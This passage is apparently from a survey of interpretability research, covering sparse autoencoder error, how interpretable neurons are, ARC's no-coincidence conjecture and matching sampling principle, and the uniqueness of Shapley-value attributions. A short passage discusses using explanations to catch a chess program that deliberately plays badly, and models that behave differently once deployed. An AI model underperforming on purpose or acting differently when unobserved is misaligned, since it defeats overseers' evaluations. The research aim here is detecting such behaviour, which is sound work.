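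The size of the unexplained part depends on the measure. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a common variant of the loss-recovered score from causal scrubbing, in which the baseline is the model's loss with the whole layer set to zero. For example, if zeroing the layer in Qwen-2.5-7B raised the loss to 10, the dictionary would recover 98.5% of the loss. But zeroing a layer can ruin a model, so even a poor dictionary may look good by comparison.

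Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposes a harsher measure based on how much training a model would need to perform as badly as one with a dictionary inserted. Inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Small increases in loss count heavily on this measure because each further improvement takes much more training. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that the conversion is difficult because it requires knowing how each model's loss would fall with more training. Even so, the same dictionary could lose about 2% of the model's performance on one measure and over 90% on another.

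Better dictionaries may not remove the remaining error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and Smith (2024) found that a linear function of h could predict about half of the error vector, h − ĥ, and more than 90% of its size. The predictable part may include features that the dictionary has not learned yet. The other part seems to contain fewer such features, and dictionaries trained on it did worse. But the model does use this part, since it accounted for a proportional share of the added loss.

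Narrowing the subject helps only partly. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that dictionaries trained on medical text left a smaller error than general-purpose ones for the same model, but a larger share of that error was non-linear. This suggests that some of what the model does is hard to express as a sum of a few fixed directions, although people might still be able to understand it if it were described another way.

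### How intelligible are single neurons?

Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons seemed too confusing. In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons could be as sparse as circuits made of dictionary features.

Which explanation is better again depends on the measure. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested a small selection of neurons against transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to imitate what a block of neurons does. After a small correction, the neurons were better at preserving the model's predictions, while the transcoders were better at reproducing the block's numerical output. The study concludes that transcoders capture some structure that doesn't matter to the model's behaviour.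 This favours neurons if we want to explain behaviour.

People may be able to pick out a few neurons without understanding them. In 2023, a project at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of a model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives a much higher estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while researchers do not yet understand about 2–4%.

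These figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The combination makes sense given the neuron's history, but someone who knew only that it detects "iy" would not have predicted "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the share changes with the threshold for ignoring weak activations, and treats the estimate as a rough guide. Some of the improvement since 2023 may therefore come from different criteria, as well as from better tools and models.

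In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron responds to questions about two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases because the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. Memorised facts may therefore have parts that people can understand, even though they have no short explanation.

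In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether written descriptions of neurons were precise enough to be useful. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with ones simulated from the descriptions, which undid 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions therefore capture much, but not all, of what matters about strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really do have several unrelated roles.

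Weaker neuron activations matter less in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where removing the weakest 92.2% raised the loss by only 2.9%. This model uses only some of its neurons for each word, and the test covered only the ones it selects, leaving alone a group that is always on. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the figure is less striking if we include that group, because the model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

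inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 models had to keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the largest model has many more neurons, the number it needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If a person could read one neuron description per second, it would take more than three days to read the descriptions for a single word.

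The neuron studies are good evidence that most parts of some large models have descriptions that people can understand. But to explain a whole answer to a person, someone would still have to group hundreds of thousands of neurons into larger units without losing too much precision.

### The case against

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that an advanced model has an explanation people can understand. They note that the model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation short enough to keep in mind would have to be about a billion times shorter than the model. They add that if such an explanation existed, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said that if there were simple rules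 for recognising pedestrians, people would have solved the problem long ago.

This is a strong argument against there being a single short explanation of everything a model does. The counting argument supports it, since much of a large model may consist of facts that nobody can compress. But people rarely understand anything complicated by holding all of it in mind. A biologist, for example, learns general principles and looks up the details. The strong version of Explanatory Optimism explicitly allows for such memory aids. And a short explanation of one behaviour wouldn't imply that the whole model could be much smaller.

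Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about exceptions is harder to answer. They say that a summary leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones and the ones for which models need most of their complexity. We can't tell from a 2.9% rise in average loss whether the loss rose evenly or mainly on a few unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes the related objection that the results of the neuron studies depend on the text researchers use. These objections matter because one of the main reasons to study a model's internals is to anticipate what it will do in untested situations. Researchers could partly answer both by reporting errors on rare and unfamiliar inputs separately from the average.

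Hendrycks and Hiscott also think that the field has achieved little. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and their account became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, partly because they were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. The neuron results, which came afterwards, are more encouraging, but they are about predicting when a neuron will fire rather than what a model will do.

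They propose studying models the way meteorologists study weather, through large-scale patterns instead of individual molecules. This means looking for representations spread across many neurons and using them to monitor or change the model's behaviour. The proposal is less pessimistic than it sounds, because it assumes that people can understand something important about a model at a coarser level. It would support a version of Explanatory Optimism that requires useful predictions about behaviour, but not one that requires a complete account of the mechanism.

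## Must there be an explanation that a machine can check?

An explanation that only a machine has to use can be as long and as unfamiliar as the network itself. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for explanations of this kind. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes writing them in a formal language, so that an algorithm can read them and estimate how a network behaves. ARC's researchers doubt that people could fully understand such explanations, but they believe every surprising behaviour of a network has one.

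### No coincidence without a reason

This belief comes from mathematics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians are often confident about statements that nobody has proved. For example, most of them believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Gowers's answer is that there is no sign of any reason for some digits to appear more often than others, and that it would be an outrageous coincidence if they did so for no reason. His no-coincidence principle is that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason.

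If 3s made up 11% of the first million digits, someone reasoning by induction would expect the pattern to continue. The no-coincidence principle implies only that the pattern has a reason, which might or might not make it continue.

The reason need not be a proof. In a certain sense, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians can explain why this should be true, but when ARC wrote about it, the only proofs assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

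ARC applies the principle to neural networks. A trained network performs far better than one with random weights, and this would be an outrageous coincidence if nothing about the trained weights accounted for it.

### Explanations that fall short of proof

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls this kind of reason a heuristic explanation. A proof must account for every way the parts of a network might interact, which the Center considers unworkable for large networks. In a heuristic explanation, we start by assuming that the parts are unrelated and revise our estimate whenever someone points out a relation between them.

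For example, suppose each input to the formula "(x1 and x2) and (x2 and x3)" is true half the time. Each bracket is then true a quarter of the time, so if we treated the brackets as independent, we would estimate that the formula is true 1/16 of the time. Accounting for the shared x2 raises the estimate to 1/8, which is correct.

ARC measures the quality of such explanations by their total surprise, which is the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus the bits of surprise that remain once we accept it. ARC's example is a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates that has eight inputs and always outputs "true". With no explanation, each of the 256 possible input combinations contributes one bit of surprise.

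| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Surprise remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an "or" | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the "not" gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each "and" in one half matches an "or" in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An "or" gate outputs "true" for three-quarters of random inputs, so knowing that the last gate is an "or" makes each "true" less surprising. The full pattern is that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half, so the circuit outputs "X or not X", which is always true. In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect that in general.

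A lookup table can be a good explanation on this measure, as long as no other explanation has a lower total. The network that memorised 1,000 coin tosses therefore has an acceptable explanation, even though it has no short one.

### A conjecture about reversible circuits

ARC applied the principle to reversible circuits to turn it into a statement that is definitely true or false. These are circuits of logic gates in which different inputs always produce different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros.

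The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a verification algorithm V that takes a circuit C and a string of bits π, called the advice, and satisfies these conditions:

- V runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input.
- For every circuit C with property P, there is an advice string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1.
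- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

For n = 5, the circuit has 15-bit inputs, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them end in five zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 32 chance of producing an output that ends in five zeros. The chance that none of them does is about (31/32)¹⁰²⁴, or roughly 10⁻¹⁴.

Some circuits have the property for a simple reason. For example, if a circuit always flips the last bit, an input that ends in 0 produces an output that ends in 1. The advice could be to follow the last wire through the circuit. V would then check that every gate either copies that bit or flips it, and that the number of flips is odd. Random circuits would almost never pass this check. According to the conjecture, a single V can recognise every kind of reason, given the right advice.

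At n = 5, however, some circuits have the property by chance. The random circuits ARC suggests would have 125 gates, with 40,320 options for each gate, so there are far more than 10¹⁴ of them. Hilton explains that ARC wanted a property so unlikely that no circuit should have it by chance. This becomes true as n grows. At n = 20, the chance is about 1 in 2 to the power of 1.5 million, but a circuit takes only around 200,000 bits to write down, so there are far too few circuits for one to have the property by chance.

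The 99% clause allows V to make mistakes. If a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and shuffles the other 2n bits at random, the chance that it has property P is about 36% at n = 5. Nothing else about the circuit shows whether it has the property, so V should accept all circuits of this kind, including the roughly 64% that lack it. The conjecture permits this because very few random circuits leave those n bits unchanged.

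### Why the conjecture is hard to settle

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. Deciding whether a circuit has property P is in coNP, because a single input can show that the answer is "no".

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is also at least as hard as every other coNP problem. Given any ordinary circuit D with n inputs and one output, we can build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings x, y and z. It leaves all three unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when D never outputs 1, that is, when D is unsatisfiable. (ARC's footnote mistakenly has "satisfiable" here.) Deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is one of the hardest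 problems in coNP.

If V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ. ARC's researchers agree, but they think the weaker conjecture could still be true, because V only has to detect some structure that makes a circuit unlike a random one.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that refuting the conjecture would prove that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ, which was still unproven in late 2026. ARC thinks a proof of the conjecture is unlikely too, because the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics. No proof or refutation seems to have appeared by December 2026.

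The same post shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions in which V makes even fewer mistakes. Its author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. An ARC researcher replied that the stronger version seemed plausible too, but that the extra assumption wasn't obviously true.

The other evidence is limited. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers report that the small circuits they found with property P all had very obvious structure. They also proved a similar principle for graphs with far more triangles than chance would predict, but consider it uninteresting because graphs offered too little variety of structure. They acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture about circuits is false.

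### Could some things be true for no reason?

One critic in that discussion raised Gödel's speed-up theorem, which implies that some short true statements have only extremely long proofs. ARC answers that a heuristic explanation doesn't have to be a proof. The critic then cited Stephen Wolfram's view that the behavior of simple systems often has no explanation simpler than running them.

Hilton replied that such cases are a problem only if they are more common than they would be by chance. There are about 1,000 statements that take ten bits to write down. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance, and these need no explanation. ARC's principle applies when there are many more than ten.

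The critic also said that mathematicians mostly study statements they find beautiful or interesting, which may be the ones most likely to have reasons. This objection seems fair. Training selects networks for their performance, so mathematicians' usual success in finding reasons for their discoveries is only weak evidence that there are reasons for what networks do.

Matolcsi (2025), who worked at ARC until January 2025, offers a possible counterexample from mathematics in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. The Hadamard conjecture states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC's researchers could find no simple argument for it. Matolcsi notes that this more or less commits ARC to believing that the conjecture either is false or has a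 simple explanation that nobody has found.

### The matching sampling principle

A circuit either has property P or doesn't, but researchers usually want to estimate a quantity, such as how often a network makes a mistake. The standard method is to run the network on random inputs and average the results. ARC's matching sampling principle is that an algorithm with a good explanation of the network can do at least as well as this sampling.

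Let M(θ; c, x) be the output of a network with architecture M and weights θ. Its input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. We want the average output over random x for a given c. ARC states the principle as follows:

- For every architecture M, there is an estimator G.
- For all weights θ, there is an explanation π whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ.
- For every tolerance ε, G(θ, π, c, ε) satisfies three requirements:
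  - Its running time is at most a constant multiple of the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times.
  - Averaged over random c, its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output over x.
  - It is mechanistic.

The limits on time and error match what sampling achieves. If ε is 0.01, for example, G may take about as long as running the network on 10,000 random inputs, and it must be about as accurate as the average of those results. The explanation can depend on the weights, but we have to choose it before we know c.

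ARC added the context c because, if there were only one average to estimate, π could state it and G could copy it. With a 50-bit context there are about 10¹⁵ possible questions. An explanation as large as a trillion-weight network can't hold all the answers, so it has to contain something more general. ARC requires accuracy only on average over c, because a particular context could encode a problem too hard for any estimator.

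### What "mechanistic" means

If G did not have to be mechanistic, the principle would be trivial, because G could ignore π and satisfy the other two requirements on average by taking random samples. The principle's content therefore depends entirely on what "mechanistic" means, which ARC has not formally defined.

Informally, ARC means that G must deduce its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and the explanation suggests only that the average output is 0. G then checks 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would give 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because nothing in the explanation connects the checked inputs to the others. If the output is always 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this fact exists, and G would need that explanation before it could give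 an estimate of 1.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* extends this rule to every part of a network. For example, an estimator may not assume that two neurons are correlated in general just because they were correlated on 100 inputs. It may examine randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't treat them as typical of the rest. However, according to the post, ARC has no clear definition of the rule.

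This restriction exists because structure can reveal events too rare to sample. Suppose a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the disaster's probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples. But if we know the failures are independent, we can estimate each failure's probability separately from about a million samples and multiply the results.

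### Results on random networks

The best evidence for the principle comes from networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied plain layered networks like those in the first section, but much wider. They wanted to estimate a network's average output over random inputs without running it on any of them.

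They start with the known distribution of the inputs, then estimate the distribution of activations in each layer in turn. They describe each distribution by its cumulants. The first are the averages, the next measure how pairs of units vary together, and the rest measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

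Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that their best method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width, when the number of layers is fixed and the target error is small enough. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, and accuracy is averaged over random weights.

In experiments on networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at the highest order of cumulants tested. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code is slower than the counts suggest because it spends most of its running time on steps that account for few of the operations.

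The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error of under 30%. Sampling is worse than guessing zero for events that rare.

These results show that an estimator can beat sampling, but they don't test whether every network has an explanation. The method uses no π, because random weights have no special structure to explain. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees hold only for random networks.

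The evidence from trained networks is less favourable. *Low probability estimation*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes experiments by Hilton's team on small language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals beat simple sampling, but the best methods that used only inputs and outputs did better still. In 2025 ARC also had a partial method for networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. This method does use an explanation, a list of certain summary statistics of the network, but ARC had not yet worked out how to combine these statistics efficiently in general.

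### Finding the explanation

An explanation may exist without anyone being able to find it. ARC therefore has a second version of its principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T uses a random seed s to choose the starting weights and the order of the data, and produces the trained weights T(s). This version requires an explaining algorithm E that takes the same seed and produces an explanation E(s) in at most a constant multiple of the training time. The estimator's error, averaged over seeds and contexts, must match that of sampling.

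Because E has the seed, it can follow the whole of training and record structure as it appears. ARC believes this may be necessary because of program obfuscation. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that, given two equally long programs with identical behaviour, no efficient method can tell which one was scrambled. If someone scrambled our two XOR networks this way, nobody could tell which result came from the network that matches the gate explanation and which from the one that matches the cases explanation.

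A scrambled program still has an explanation, since whoever scrambled it could describe the original and the steps that followed. But scrambling can prevent anyone else from finding that explanation in the finished weights. Training doesn't deliberately scramble a network, so trained networks may be much easier to explain than this worst case.

Having to watch the whole of training also creates a practical problem. Matolcsi points out that a company may want to keep adapting a base model it trained years earlier. ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights would have the same problem.

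The explanation may also be impossible to check. The no-coincidence conjecture requires V to reject bad advice for most circuits, but ARC doesn't require G to verify π. Suppose a training algorithm tries many sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. E can detect this and include it in its output, but there may be no short proof of it. ARC considers a version in which G could check the explanation, but G's running time would have to increase by a factor proportional to the number of weights. For a network with a trillion weights, G could take a trillion times longer.

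Finding the circuit behind a network's behaviour is hard too. Even checking a proposed circuit can be coNP-hard. For example, if a network computes a logical formula, an empty circuit that always outputs 0 reproduces its behaviour exactly when no input satisfies the formula. Federico Adolfi and colleagues proved in 2024 that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable, and that many remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough.

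These results concern the hardest possible networks. If widely held beliefs in computer science are correct, no fast method can always succeed, but one could still work on the networks people actually train. ARC's "train and explain" version avoids the worst case by giving E the training history and judging the results on average.

### Facts that come from the data

Matolcsi's main worry is that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words often appeared together in its training data. An explanation has to take this behaviour as given. But if an explanation may do that, it might also assume that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, which is what ARC wants to explain.

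A related problem is deciding what is worth explaining. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. A search for better explanations might spend its time deriving the theory of gravity, which the model doesn't use, and never reach the parts of the model that matter for safety.

In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, ARC gave a clearer answer than it had in 2025. An explanation may take facts about the data as given, but it must account for everything the network computes from them. It should also assume the simplest facts that are enough. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. To avoid explaining too much, ARC now wants π to cover only the structure the model learned and leaves unstructured details to G.

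This answer makes the goal clearer, but ARC hasn't tested it on a real model yet. ARC would first have to explain networks whose inputs follow a known rule, then learn the distribution of real inputs from examples. Mistakes about that distribution could matter a lot. *Where did D go* argues that ARC's estimates use a naive distribution of inputs, so the estimates could miss a model that behaves differently once people start using it.

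### Two bets on the outcome

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes the programme as two bets in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation of an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon itself, and he gives this less than even odds.

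For the first bet, he argues that people have eventually understood nearly every surprising result of a computational experiment, such as simulated billiard balls that gather on one side of the table. He thinks large networks differ from these cases only in complexity. For the second bet, he notes that mathematicians have discovered thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. He hopes that if training can find complicated behaviours, a similar process can find their explanations.

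Christiano also describes how people could use an explanation that they can't read. An algorithm could use an explanation of a chess program to estimate the program's chance of winning from a given position, with less computation than playing the games out. If the program deliberately played badly in some positions, the estimate for those positions would be lower, even though the algorithm never describes the program as trying to lose.

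He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete, while Matolcsi puts the chance at roughly zero. Christiano says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the small AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

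## When axioms single out one explanation

ARC's claims about existence are still conjectures. But mathematicians have proved that four conditions determine exactly one way to divide a prediction into attributions, which are scores for each part of the input.

### Shapley's axioms

Lloyd Shapley published the conditions in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a game among players who cooperate. Let N be the set of n players, and let v(S) be what the group S would earn without the others, with v(∅) = 0. A rule gives each player i a share φᵢ. Shapley's axioms are:

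- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: if two players add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them, they get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets 0.
- Additivity: if we add two games together, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

Only one rule satisfies all four:

φᵢ = sum over groups S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

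The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i if the players arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount a player adds on arrival.

We can apply this to the earlier model, whose score is 0.6 max(x1, x2) + 0.4 x3, with all three inputs equal to 1. The inputs are the players, and v(S) is the score when we set every input outside S to 0. Input x1 adds 0.6 if it arrives before x2 and nothing if it arrives after, so its average contribution is 0.3. The same is true of x2, while x3 always adds 0.4. The Shapley values are therefore 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to the score of 1.

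### Why only one rule works

The proof breaks each game into simple pieces. Each piece is a game that is worth an amount c if every member of some group T is present and nothing otherwise. The axioms determine every player's share in such a game. Players outside T add nothing, so they get 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and efficiency makes each share c/|T|.

Every game is a sum of such pieces in exactly one way. The three-input model is the sum of four pieces: 0.6 for x1, 0.6 for x2, −0.6 for x1 and x2 together, and 0.4 for x3. The negative piece corrects for counting the 0.6 twice. By additivity, x1 gets 0.6 from its own piece and −0.3 from the shared one, for a total of 0.3. The same calculation works for any game, so at most one rule can satisfy the axioms, and the average over arrival orders does satisfy them.

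Shapley's original theorem covered only games in which two separate groups together are always worth at least the sum of their separate values. The three-input model is not such a game, because x1 and x2 are worth 0.6 each alone and only 0.6 together. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* proves the theorem for all games. It also shows that the axioms no longer determine a single rule if they apply only to games in which every group has value 0 or 1 and adding players never lowers a group's value. Additivity doesn't constrain the rule on these games, because the sum of two of them gives some group a value of 2 and so falls outside the class.

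Uniqueness therefore depends on how a rule treats games other than the one we care about. Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that it is enough to apply the axioms to the versions of v in which only some players can contribute, and to sums and differences of these, rather than to every possible game.

### From games to models

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made Shapley values popular in machine learning under the name SHAP. They noticed that six existing methods all explained a prediction as a sum of contributions from its inputs, and they asked which method of this form was best. They proposed three requirements:

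- Local accuracy: the contributions and a constant add up to the model's score.
- Missingness: an input that is absent from the original example gets 0.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much to every group as before, its attribution doesn't fall.

Lundberg and Lee claimed that only Shapley values meet these requirements. They relied on a 1985 theorem by H. Peyton Young, who had replaced additivity and the null player axiom with a condition like consistency. Young's theorem also assumes symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee believed was redundant.

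The three requirements do not single out one attribution rule. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave a counterexample that uses one fixed arrival order instead of averaging over all of them. In the three-input model, the order x1, x2, x3 gives attributions of 0.6, 0 and 0.4, while putting x2 first gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Both rules meet all three requirements, and so does any weighted average of such rules, so infinitely many rules qualify.

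Adding symmetry back solves the problem. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) proves a corrected theorem and shows that the published formula also gave the wrong total in a small example. By then Lundberg and Lee's paper had more than 29,000 citations. The mistake did little harm to the method because SHAP's attributions are symmetric, but it shows that a uniqueness claim can depend heavily on one condition that looks minor.

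### What it means for an input to be absent

A player can stay out of a game, but most models need a value for every input. To calculate v(S), we have to choose what to put in place of the absent inputs, and the axioms don't determine that choice.

Suppose we set x2 to 1 when it is absent and set the other absent inputs to 0. The maximum of x1 and x2 is then always 1, so neither input adds anything. The Shapley values become 0, 0 and 0.4. They add up to 0.4 because the score is already 0.6 when all the inputs are absent.

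We could also use the training data. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 are each 1 in half of the examples, independently of one another. To show how two common methods differ, we add an input x4 that the model ignores but that always equals x3 in the data. All four inputs are 1 in the example we want to explain.

| What replaces the absent inputs | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every input | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
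| 1 for x2 and 0 for the others | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Values from a random training example | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Values from a random training example that matches the known inputs | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each row gives the unique Shapley value for its own v. In the last row, x4 gets as much credit as x3 even though the model never uses x4. This is because x3 is on whenever x4 is, so learning that x4 is on raises the expected score. The null player axiom still holds, but it applies to v, which in this row depends on the data as well as the model.

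Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in a real model. They trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten measurements of 442 patients, and the model used only three of the measurements. The method in the last row still gave credit to the other seven. They point out that someone checking a model for fairness might wrongly conclude that it relies on a characteristic it ignores.

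This method also gives odd results when measurements are precise. If nobody else in the data shares any of a patient's exact values, any single value identifies the patient. Whichever input is added first then gets all the credit, so all ten inputs get equal attributions. Averaging over similar patients avoids this, but the results depend on how similar the patients must be.

Fixed replacement values have their own problems. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that zero can be an arbitrary choice, since its meaning can depend on how someone coded the data. Using averages instead gives no credit to height or weight when a person is average in both. As with the deletion tests, mixing real and replacement values can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data.

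Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the method in the last row of the table, then suggested approximating it by treating the inputs as independent, which in effect replaces absent inputs with random values from the data. The two methods agree if the inputs are independent, but otherwise software may compute a different quantity from the one in the definition. Researchers had not settled on a single definition by 2025. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) analysed three versions separately, and *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in absent inputs, including one that follows the causal relations between inputs.

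Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That seems too strong, because the replacement values can reflect what someone wants to know. For example, they suggest explaining a refused loan by comparing the applicant with a profile of the same age, so that age, which the applicant can't change, gets no credit. Once we choose a comparison, the theorem gives one answer. But it doesn't help us choose the comparison, and there is often no obvious choice.

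### Other choices and other axioms

The result also depends on which output we explain. Suppose the three-input model approves an application if its score is at least 0.5, and we explain the decision instead of the score, again with 0 for absent inputs. Either x1 or x2 is enough for approval, but x3 alone is not. The Shapley values are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so x3, which gets the most credit for the score, gets none for the decision. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, also found that the most important input and the sign of an attribution could change depending on whether they explained the probability, the log-odds or the final decision of the same model.

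Even if we agree on the output and the replacement values, different axioms can single out different explanations. When inputs can take any value in a range, infinitely many rules satisfy Shapley's four axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi compare two of them: the Shapley value with fixed replacement values, and integrated gradients, which moves all the inputs gradually from their replacement values to their real ones and adds up each input's effect along the way.

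Both rules satisfy the four axioms and give the same attributions whatever units we use for the inputs. Apart from some technical conditions, one more axiom is enough to determine each rule:

- The Shapley value is the only one for which raising an input never lowers its attribution, provided that raising the input never lowers the score.
- Integrated gradients is the only one that gives credit in proportion to the inputs whenever the score depends only on their sum and the replacement values are 0.

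For example, let the score be (x1 + x2)³, with x1 = 5 and x2 = 1, so the total to divide is 216. Integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs. The Shapley values are 170 and 46. Both extra axioms sound reasonable, and we can't tell from the model which to prefer.

A uniqueness theorem is therefore only as convincing as its axioms and the way the problem was posed. Some of Shapley's axioms are easier to justify than others. Giving no credit to an input that the model ignores is hard to object to, although some definitions of v give such an input credit anyway. Additivity makes sense for a model that averages the outputs of several smaller models, since we would expect its attributions to be the average of theirs. Efficiency assumes that explaining a prediction means dividing up a total. That suits players sharing money, but someone who wants to know what would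 happen if an input changed has no total to divide.

### When no method can pass every test

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that efficiency can make attributions useless for answering such questions. They considered every method that is both complete and linear. Completeness is their name for efficiency, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score on some reference inputs. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

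Suppose we see only an input's attribution and have to decide whether a small increase in that input would raise or lower the score. Let p be the lowest probability of a right answer among models where the score rises, and let q be the lowest among models where it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, whatever method we use to decide,

p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives p + q = 1, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem also covers other questions about how the score changes near an example, such as whether an input has any effect there.

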